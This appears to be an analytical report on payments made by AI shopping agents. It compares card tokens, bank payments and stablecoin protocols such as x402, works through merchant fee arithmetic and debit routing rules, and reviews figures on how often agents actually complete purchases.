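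Few US online stores offer bank payments at checkout, but they are common in Brazil, India and the Netherlands. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said in October 2025 that agent payments would be very hard for local payment networks. That month, India's national payments operator announced a pilot with OpenAI and the processor Razorpay that lets people pay inside ChatGPT through UPI, the country's instant bank payment system. The pilot suggests that a large local network can at least begin to handle agent payments, though it doesn't prove that local networks can do so at scale.

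### Stablecoins and x402

x402 is an open protocol for paying for something as part of an ordinary web request. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and left largely unused until the crypto exchange Coinbase built a payment protocol around it. If an agent wants a piece of data that costs one cent, a stablecoin payment works like this:

1. The agent requests the data.
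2. The seller's server answers with code 402, the price, the currencies it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for one cent, using a private key.
4. The agent repeats the request with the authorization attached.
5. The server checks the authorization, usually through a company called a facilitator, which also submits the payment to a blockchain. The server then sends the data.

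An agent paying from a crypto wallet needs no account with the seller, and the seller gets the money within seconds. However, the consumer can get a refund only if the seller agrees to send the money back. Anyone who has the wallet's private key can spend what is in it, so it's safer to give an agent a wallet with a small balance.

The x402 protocol is separate from stablecoins. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, describes it as a messaging language that can carry credit card, debit card or stablecoin payments (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*). Mastercard can therefore adopt x402 without giving up cards.

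| Method | Where it works | Merchant's cost | Speed | Can the consumer reverse it? | Who controls the credential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard agentic token | Most online stores that take Mastercard | Card fees | Approval in seconds, money in a day or more | Yes, through a chargeback | Mastercard and the issuer |
| Visa agent token | Most online stores that take Visa | Card fees | Same as Mastercard | Yes, through a chargeback | Visa and the issuer |
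| Digital wallet | Stores that have added the wallet | Card fees, or the wallet company's own price | Approval in seconds | Chargeback for a card, the wallet's policy for a balance | The wallet company, along with the network if it uses a card |
| Bank payment | Few US stores, but many in some other countries | Often low | Seconds for an instant transfer, a day or more for a direct debit | Usually only an unauthorized direct debit | The consumer's bank |
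| Stablecoin through x402 | Mainly data and software services | A very small fee, plus any conversion to dollars | Seconds | No | Whoever has the private key |

### What the merchant pays

Most US interchange rates have a percentage and a fixed part:

fee = rate × price + fixed fee

The fixed part hardly matters for a pair of shoes but makes up most of the fee on very small payments. The table applies each rate to the $139.50 shoes and to 1,000 software requests that an agent makes at one cent each. The card rates are the April 2026 online rates in Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Interchange Fees*. Regulated debit means a debit card from a bank with at least $10 billion in assets, because federal rules cap interchange on those cards. The other rates are assumptions.

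| Method and rate | Shoes, $139.50 | 1,000 separate payments of 1 cent | One pooled payment of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ("Core") credit, 1.89% + 10¢ | $2.74 | $100.19 | $0.29 |
| "World" credit, 2.2% + 10¢ | $3.17 | $100.22 | $0.32 |
| Regulated debit, 0.05% + 22¢ | $0.29 | $220.01 | $0.23 |
| Unregulated debit, 1.6% + 15¢ | $2.38 | $150.16 | $0.31 |
| Wallet balance, assumed 3.5% + 49¢ | $5.37 | $490.35 | $0.84 |
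| Instant bank transfer, assumed flat 25¢ | $0.25 | $250.00 | $0.25 |
| Stablecoin through x402, assumed 0.1¢ | Less than $0.01 | $1.00 | Less than $0.01 |

The card rows leave out what the network and the acquirer charge, so a merchant's full cost would be higher.

Nearly all of the fee on regulated debit is fixed, so it is the cheapest card for the shoes and the most expensive for the one-cent requests. On a World card, any payment below about 10 cents costs the seller more in interchange than it brings in. Some types of sale have a lower fixed fee. Mastercard's US rate schedule (2026) lists a base rate of 1.90% plus 4 cents for convenience purchases on a World card. Even if software requests qualified for that rate, which seems doubtful, the seller would pay about $40 to collect $10 in one-cent payments.

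If the seller charges the World card once for all 1,000 requests, interchange falls from $100.22 to 32 cents. To keep interchange at or below 5% of sales, the seller would need to pool at least 358 requests into each charge. Software companies already do something similar when they sell prepaid credit, so an agent that needs 1,000 requests from one seller has little need for stablecoins. But prepaid credit works badly when the agent needs one request from each of 1,000 sellers.

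Stablecoins also have a fixed cost per payment. At the assumed tenth of a cent, the seller still loses 10% of its revenue from one-cent requests, and would lose all of it if it charged a tenth of a cent per request. The shoe store would also probably want dollars. If a processor charged 1.5% (also an assumed rate) to accept the stablecoin and pay out dollars, the store would pay $2.09 on the shoes, which is less than the fee on a World card but about seven times the fee on regulated debit.

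Using a token can change the fee a store pays. The Kansas City Fed (2026) charts separate "non-tokenized" rates for Visa credit cards on a $40 online sale, but not for Mastercard's. Visa introduced the distinction in 2022 to encourage merchants to use tokens, so a store might pay slightly less when an agent uses a Visa token than when someone types in a Visa number.

### Agent Pay for Machines

Mastercard's main answer to the problem of tiny payments is Agent Pay for Machines, which it announced on the same day as Visa's deal with OpenAI. Mastercard (2026) designed it for payments as small as fractions of a cent. Mastercard explains the process using a coffee shop whose agent builds a website. The 1,000 software requests would work roughly like this:

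1. The business approves a $10 spending limit and chooses how to fund it, for example with a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit facility. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, records the approval.
2. The agent sends a signed voucher with each request. The seller can check the voucher without waiting for a blockchain or a bank.
3. The seller collects vouchers and submits them for settlement together.
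4. Mastercard guarantees the settlement, and the seller receives ordinary money or stablecoins.

Mastercard's service pools requests and adds a guarantee. A seller that pools requests on its own provides the data first and takes the risk that the final charge will fail. Mastercard's guarantee removes at least some of that risk, and the buyer and seller don't have to use the same kind of money. Whether the service is cheaper than x402 with stablecoins depends on Mastercard's prices per voucher and per settlement, which its announcement doesn't include.

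The guarantee also protects sellers more clearly than buyers. A buyer who pays one cent for useless data is unlikely to dispute the charge, and shouldn't, because the average chargeback costs a merchant $128. Spending limits are a more practical way to protect buyers when payments are this small.

Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, reports that storing permissions on public blockchains lets several parties check whether an agent is acting as instructed. But if sellers can read the coffee shop's budget, they can charge it more. Verifiable Intent hides the consumer's limit from stores for this reason, and Mastercard would need a similar protection for the shop's budget.

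The partners include several companies with competing payment systems, such as Coinbase, Stripe and Tempo. Stripe and Tempo developed the Machine Payments Protocol, and Tempo says it is working with Mastercard on compatibility. Mastercard seems to want to supply the permissions and the guarantee whichever protocol carries the payment. Its planned purchase of BVNK, a London company that helps merchants accept stablecoins and convert them to local money, fits that aim. Digital Transactions reported in August that Mastercard would pay $1.5 billion, plus up to $300 million depending on results, and expected to complete the deal by the end of 2026.

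Mastercard's Lambert told Weiss that machine payments wouldn't bring in much revenue in 2027 but could be a meaningful market within five years. He was more confident that chatbots would handle a meaningful share of online shopping than that machine payments would take off.

### The Alchemy partnership

Mastercard's September virtual card, which apparently came out of its partnership with Alchemy, lets an agent buy from ordinary online stores without asking its owner each time.

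A virtual card is useful for small automated purchases, such as a $12 web address or a $5 stock photo, but impractical for one-cent payments because each purchase still carries a fixed card fee. The interchange fee on a World Mastercard would be about 4% of the price of the $5 photo, but ten times the price of a one-cent request.

In June, Alchemy also launched a similar product with Visa, called AgentCard. It pays with Visa tokens by default but will also support crypto and payment protocols made for agents, according to The Block's *Alchemy unveils Visa-powered virtual payment card for AI agents* (2026). An agent with both options could use the card at the shoe store and stablecoins for data. That seems more likely than one method replacing the other.

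Christian Rau, a Mastercard executive who works on digital assets, made a similar distinction in November. He separated payments between agents from agents' purchases at merchants, which would use stored credentials, according to EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* (2026). He expects payments between agents to serve uses that haven't emerged yet.

### Will cards prevail?

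In July 2026, Miebach predicted that cards would prevail when AI agents make purchases. The case for cards is strong for purchases like the shoes. An agent with a card token can pay at millions of stores, most of which don't accept stablecoins. A credit card also lets the consumer pay weeks later, earn rewards and dispute a purchase that goes wrong. Dispute rights matter more when an agent chooses the store, because the consumer may never have heard of the store.

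The usual argument against tokenized cards is merchant fees. The store pays $3.17 in interchange if the consumer uses a World card and 29 cents for regulated debit, so it could offer up to $2.88 off for using debit and be no worse off. People often ignore such offers because changing cards takes effort. An agent can compare them instantly, and it gets no benefit from a one-click checkout.

This consumer, though, would give up $2.79 in rewards by switching to debit, so even the full $2.88 discount would leave them only 9 cents better off, and they would lose the free credit. A consumer whose Core card earns no rewards would be $2.45 better off with debit if the store passed on the whole saving. Fee competition is therefore most likely to draw agents away from cards that give their holders little, and agents could keep using rewards cards much longer.

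Agents could change the bargaining between merchants and card networks. Mastercard says interchange must be balanced, because fewer merchants want to accept cards when it is too high and banks have less reason to issue them when it is too low. Merchants today usually accept cards because shoppers might leave if they didn't. An agent with several payment methods would use another one, so a store could refuse cards with high fees with less risk of losing the sale.

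This pressure exists mainly in the United States. The European Union caps interchange on most consumer cards at 0.3% for credit and 0.2% for debit. On a €139.50 pair of shoes, that is 42 or 28 cents, which leaves little for a store to share with an agent.

Very small payments are the best argument against cards. At one cent each, the fixed fee makes separate card payments uneconomical, and credit, rewards and chargebacks are worth almost nothing. A card may still fund a $10 budget for a thousand requests, as it can in Agent Pay for Machines. Mastercard would then be right that cards have a place in machine payments, although the card would no longer be used to pay each seller directly.

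### Tokens and debit routing

A US debit card with a Mastercard logo normally also works on at least one other network, such as STAR, NYCE or Pulse. The merchant can choose which network carries the payment, and large merchants routinely choose the cheapest.

Suppose the consumer buys the shoes with a debit card from a small bank. The store pays $2.38 at Mastercard's unregulated rate. If the other network charged an assumed 0.8% plus 15 cents, the store would pay $1.27 and save $1.11. The saving is smaller on a large bank's card, because the federal cap limits interchange to 29 cents on either network. The store may still save on the networks' own fees.

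Tokens can take away a store's choice of payment network. If the store sends a Mastercard token to the STAR network, STAR has to ask Mastercard for the real card number before it can send the payment to the bank. If Mastercard refuses, the store has to use Mastercard's network.

In a December 2022 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Mastercard wouldn't convert tokens for competing networks when shoppers paid online with a debit card in a wallet such as Apple Pay, although it did so for wallet payments in stores. Under a settlement the FTC made final in May 2023, Mastercard must give competing networks the account information they need to process tokenized debit payments.

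The order predates agentic tokens, but they raise the same problem. A store that accepts an agentic token depends on Mastercard to convert it. The store can keep its routing choice by insisting on real card numbers, but Mastercard then won't issue an agentic token for that store.

If another network carries the payment, Mastercard would have to do more than convert the token. During the conversion, it would also have to check the one-time code and the token's limits, then pass on the results and the Agent Pay label. Otherwise, the merchant would have to choose between a lower fee and the protections that make agentic tokens worthwhile. Before accepting debit cards from agents, a merchant should ask its processor whether it can route those payments over another network, and which checks would still apply.

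### The rules and the open cases

Merchants' routing rights come from a 2010 law, the Durbin Amendment, which the Federal Reserve applies through Regulation II. Since July 2023, the regulation has stated explicitly that banks must enable at least two unaffiliated networks for online debit payments as well as for payments in stores. It also bars networks from blocking a merchant's choice between them. Neither rule covers credit cards. The Credit Card Competition Act, a bill that senators first introduced in 2022, would extend routing rights to credit cards issued by the largest banks.

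In August 2025, a federal judge in North Dakota ruled that the Federal Reserve had set the debit fee cap unlawfully high, but left the cap in force while the case went to appeal. Mastercard's April 2026 rates still follow it. A lower cap would make regulated debit even cheaper for the shoe store, and a smaller fixed fee would reduce the cost of accepting payments of a dollar or two.

The Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, alleging that it illegally monopolized debit payments, partly through contracts that penalize merchants for using other networks. A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. Mastercard isn't a defendant, but a ruling on those contracts could affect how freely merchants can route debit payments made by AI agents on either network.

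The merchants' class action, which began in 2005, is over credit card fees. In November 2025, Visa and Mastercard agreed to cut average US credit interchange by 0.1 percentage points for five years, subject to court approval. That would save the store 14 cents on the shoes. The agreement would also cap rates on standard consumer cards at 1.25%. Mastercard's April 2026 rate for Core cards was still 1.89% plus 10 cents, which suggests the cap had not yet taken effect.

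For agents, the most important part of that agreement may be that merchants could accept standard consumer cards while refusing premium ones, which include many rewards cards. If the consumer had chosen a premium card and the shoe store refused those, the agent couldn't pay with it there, even if its token worked.

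## How much agents are buying, and what shoppers accept

A merchant deciding how much work to put into agentic tokens needs to know how many purchases agents make. Published figures range from a fifth of all online sales to one order in several thousand, mostly because they measure different things. The table applies the four common measures to the running shoes.

| What happens | What it counts as | Could it involve an agentic token? |
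|---|---|---|
| The consumer asks a chatbot about shoes and clicks a link to the store | A visit from an AI service | No, because any payment comes from the consumer |
| The consumer buys the pair that an AI service recommended | A purchase that AI influenced | No, if the consumer checks out in person |
| The agent fills the basket, and the consumer approves it before the agent pays | An agent purchase with a final human click | Yes, if the platform uses a card network's program |
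| The agent buys the shoes within limits the consumer set earlier | An agent purchase without a final click | Yes, on the same condition |

### Visits and recommendations

Visits from AI services to US retail sites rose 91% from a year earlier on Cyber Monday, 30 November, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). These visitors are people who clicked a link, not AI agents. The two-year increase was 1,373%, which implies that visits grew almost eightfold in the previous year, so growth has slowed a lot. Mastercard still cites a 4,700% rise from July 2025 to urge stores to act.

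A November analysis by the consultancy Bain found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic (cited in Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

On Cyber Monday, visitors from AI tools were 72% more likely to buy than visitors from other sources, up from 17% a year earlier. Adobe's figure for September was higher, at 90% (Sugue, 2026, *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*). The gap may have narrowed on Cyber Monday because discounts make everyone more likely to buy. The gap doesn't show that AI persuades people, since someone who has already compared shoes in a chat is closer to buying than someone who taps an advertisement.

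If *s* is AI's share of visits and *r* is how often its visitors buy relative to others, then

AI's share of orders = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* at 1% and *r* at 1.72, links from AI services lead to about 1.7% of orders.

Estimates of AI's influence are much higher. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in Cyber Week, or 21% of the total, according to 钛媒体's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). Afterward, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Both figures could be right, because a consumer can ask a chatbot for advice and then go to the store without clicking a link, but many of the shoppers who used AI would have bought something anyway.

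Retailers' own figures have a similar problem. Wahba reports that Walmart said users of its Sparky assistant spend 35% more per order than the average customer. That figure measures order size rather than conversion rate, and people with a lot to buy may be more likely to ask for help. Target's chief executive told analysts in November that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of sales.

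### Purchases that agents complete

AI agents rarely reached the checkout in August 2025, when 86.6% of their traffic went to product and search pages, according to the security company HUMAN Security, so their visits can't be counted as purchases. Visits have kept growing since. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents on commercetools, a platform for online stores, quadrupled in a month during Black Week.

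The figures for completed purchases show very fast growth from almost nothing:

- Stripe said that spending through agents reached 115 times its 1 September level over the Black Friday weekend, an annual rate of more than $1 billion, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍* (2026).
- Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counted 197 times as many agent orders in Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) doesn't give the number of orders.
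- Shopify said that agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, also without a dollar amount, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*.

Stripe's figure is the most useful because it can be compared with total sales. An annual rate of $1 billion is about $2.7 million a day, and Adobe put US online spending on Black Friday at $13.1 billion. At that rate, agents using Stripe accounted for roughly one dollar in 4,800. The ratio is rough because other companies also process agents' payments and some of Stripe's purchases may have been outside the United States. But *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a similar estimate, that agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150.

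The 115-fold growth also started from a small base. Agents using Stripe were spending only about $24,000 a day at the start of September, before Meta introduced its Muse agent.

Agents also place larger orders, averaging $218 this season in Forter's data, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Travel raises the average, and flights, trips and accommodation made up more than 40% of agent spending on Stripe in early and mid-November. On Black Friday, retail made up 63%. A few purchases exceeded $10,000, according to *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026).

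Forter's count combines purchases with and without a final human click. Muse, which asks the user to approve each purchase, placed 53% of the agent orders in the week ending 29 November. ChatGPT placed another 18%, and users of its new wallet also confirm what they buy. So people probably made the final click on most of these orders. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of purchases that agents complete alone.

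### How many of these purchases use Mastercard's tokens

Agent purchases can grow without growth in the use of agentic tokens. According to Konrad (2026) in *Data*, Muse, Grok and Instinct all pay through Link, Stripe's wallet. Those three agents placed 78% of the orders in Forter's latest week. A Link purchase may still charge a Mastercard, but that doesn't make it an Agent Pay transaction. Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe's lead in agent payments worries the card networks.

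Mastercard has announced live agent transactions but doesn't say how many there have been. Its guide for stores cites transactions in Thailand, where it worked with Krungthai Card, and in Latin America, where it worked with Santander. These announcements show that the technology works with particular banks, but each could be based on a single purchase.

According to Mastercard's guide, Visa expected millions of agent transactions by the 2026 holiday season. If purchases averaged $218, as Forter found, Stripe's annual rate would equal about 12,600 purchases a day, or 4.6 million a year. Visa's forecast is therefore plausible for a full year across all payment companies, but Stripe's agents alone would take almost three months to reach one million.

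Mastercard's 49.3 billion third-quarter transactions come to about 536 million a day. Even if all of Stripe's agent purchases had gone through Agent Pay, they would have been roughly one in 43,000 Mastercard transactions. Mastercard's results don't list agent purchases separately, which isn't surprising given how small that share is.

### What became of Instant Checkout

Agents were buying far less than they do now when OpenAI closed Instant Checkout in March 2026, with only about a dozen merchants connected. Purchases through commerce protocols continued after the closure. Forter found that ChatGPT orders using the Agentic Commerce Protocol made up a quarter of all agent orders this autumn, from September to November. Wahba describes a newer arrangement in which Target's customers tell ChatGPT about an occasion, get product ideas and buy the products in a single checkout.

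However, most of the growth came from agents that fill in the store's own pages. Their share of agent orders on Forter's network rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Total agent orders grew about 16-fold over roughly the same period. Orders through store pages therefore grew about 85-fold, while orders through protocols nearly quadrupled.

Stores don't have to connect to anything before Muse can shop there, so Muse avoids the problem that limited Instant Checkout to a dozen merchants. The store also keeps its own checkout and its relationship with the customer. This supports the advice to start with Mastercard's Level 1, which covers ordinary pages and forms. A large retailer may still want a protocol connection, but it should choose one that serves several agents.

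### Who makes the final click

Many shoppers like AI's advice but don't want it to spend their money. In research ACI Worldwide commissioned and published in September 2026, only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant make purchases without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. "We want to be the ones to make that final click," ACI's Dan Coates told Sataua. Shoppers most valued price-drop alerts and comparisons between retailers, Sataua reports, and neither feature requires the AI to make a payment.

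Shoppers may be more reluctant to let agents buy clothes, because many people enjoy choosing them, than routine items such as printer ink. But broader figures also suggest reluctance. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. The article also cites an October poll that Morning Consult conducted for Visa, which may be the source of both numbers.

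Surveys that ask about "agents" without mentioning payment get much higher numbers. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australian consumers, 37% had tried a personal AI agent and 78% trusted AI's recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*, published on 25 November. Mastercard's guide cites an April 2026 Visa figure that nearly 47% of US shoppers use AI agents for at least one shopping activity. Most respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot that answers questions, because agents would place far more than one order in 6,150 if that many people let them pay.

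Pablo Fourez told PYMNTS that Mastercard expects people to become more willing to shop with AI agents as they gain experience. The company told Sataua that AI use is "a matter of when, not if".

Shoppers appear to be at least trying purchases through AI agents. According to Stripe, 41% of those who bought through agents over the Black Friday weekend were doing so for the first time. The other 59% had done so before, although some may have started only a few weeks earlier. Neither figure measures whether experienced users stop checking what the agent buys. An agent platform could find out by tracking how many users turn off the final confirmation after their fifth or tenth purchase, and how many later turn it back on.

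Using agents builds trust only if the purchases go well. This autumn, Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, with each agent making 15 trips. Only 57% of the 330 trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, Wahba reports. At that rate, an agent sent on five trips would have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all of them, assuming the outcomes are independent. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask the right questions, and better payment tokens can't fix those problems. For now, shoppers seem right to want to approve purchases themselves.

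### What a merchant should measure

Industry averages are a poor basis for a particular store's budget. Before spending more on agent payments, a merchant should collect five numbers for agents and compare each with its ordinary online orders:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent visits | Visits from recognized agents ÷ all visits | Agents that don't sign their requests can look like people or ordinary bots |
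| Completed orders | Orders ÷ visits that reach the checkout | One purchase may take several visits, and some agents only compare prices |
| Approval rate | Payments that issuers authorize ÷ payments submitted | The store's own fraud tool may reject orders before an issuer sees them |
| Fraud rate | Value of fraudulent orders ÷ value of all orders | Consumers may report an agent's mistake as fraud |
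| Dispute rate | Chargebacks ÷ orders, grouped by the month of the order | Recent months look too good, because disputes can arrive 120 days later |

Purchases by people who click through from chatbots should be counted separately from agent orders. Combining the two would make agents look much more successful at the checkout than they are.

The comparison should also use orders of similar size. Suppose issuers approve 91% of a store's agent payments and 96% of the rest, but agents' orders average $218 and the others $98. Issuers may be approving fewer agent payments just because the orders are larger. The merchant should check the approval rate for non-agent orders around $218 before concluding that the token is the cause.

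Small numbers are the biggest difficulty. If a store has had no disputes in *n* agent orders, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ *n*

After a store has had 30 orders from agents without a dispute, the true dispute rate for such orders could still be as high as 10%. The store would need about 500 dispute-free orders to show that the rate is no higher than an ordinary 0.6%.

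An independent shoe store with 20,000 online orders a year would get about three from agents if Manic's ratio applied to it. It can't learn anything about disputes from three orders, so it should ask its processor for combined figures from many merchants. It also couldn't justify much spending. If it earns $40 on a pair of shoes, a $5,000 project needs 125 additional sales to break even, and an agent order counts as additional only if the customer wouldn't otherwise have bought from the store.

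This could change quickly. If agents' share of orders grew another 16-fold, the same store would get about 52 agent orders a year. Those orders still wouldn't pay for the project, but they would be enough to show whether agents regularly get stuck at checkout.
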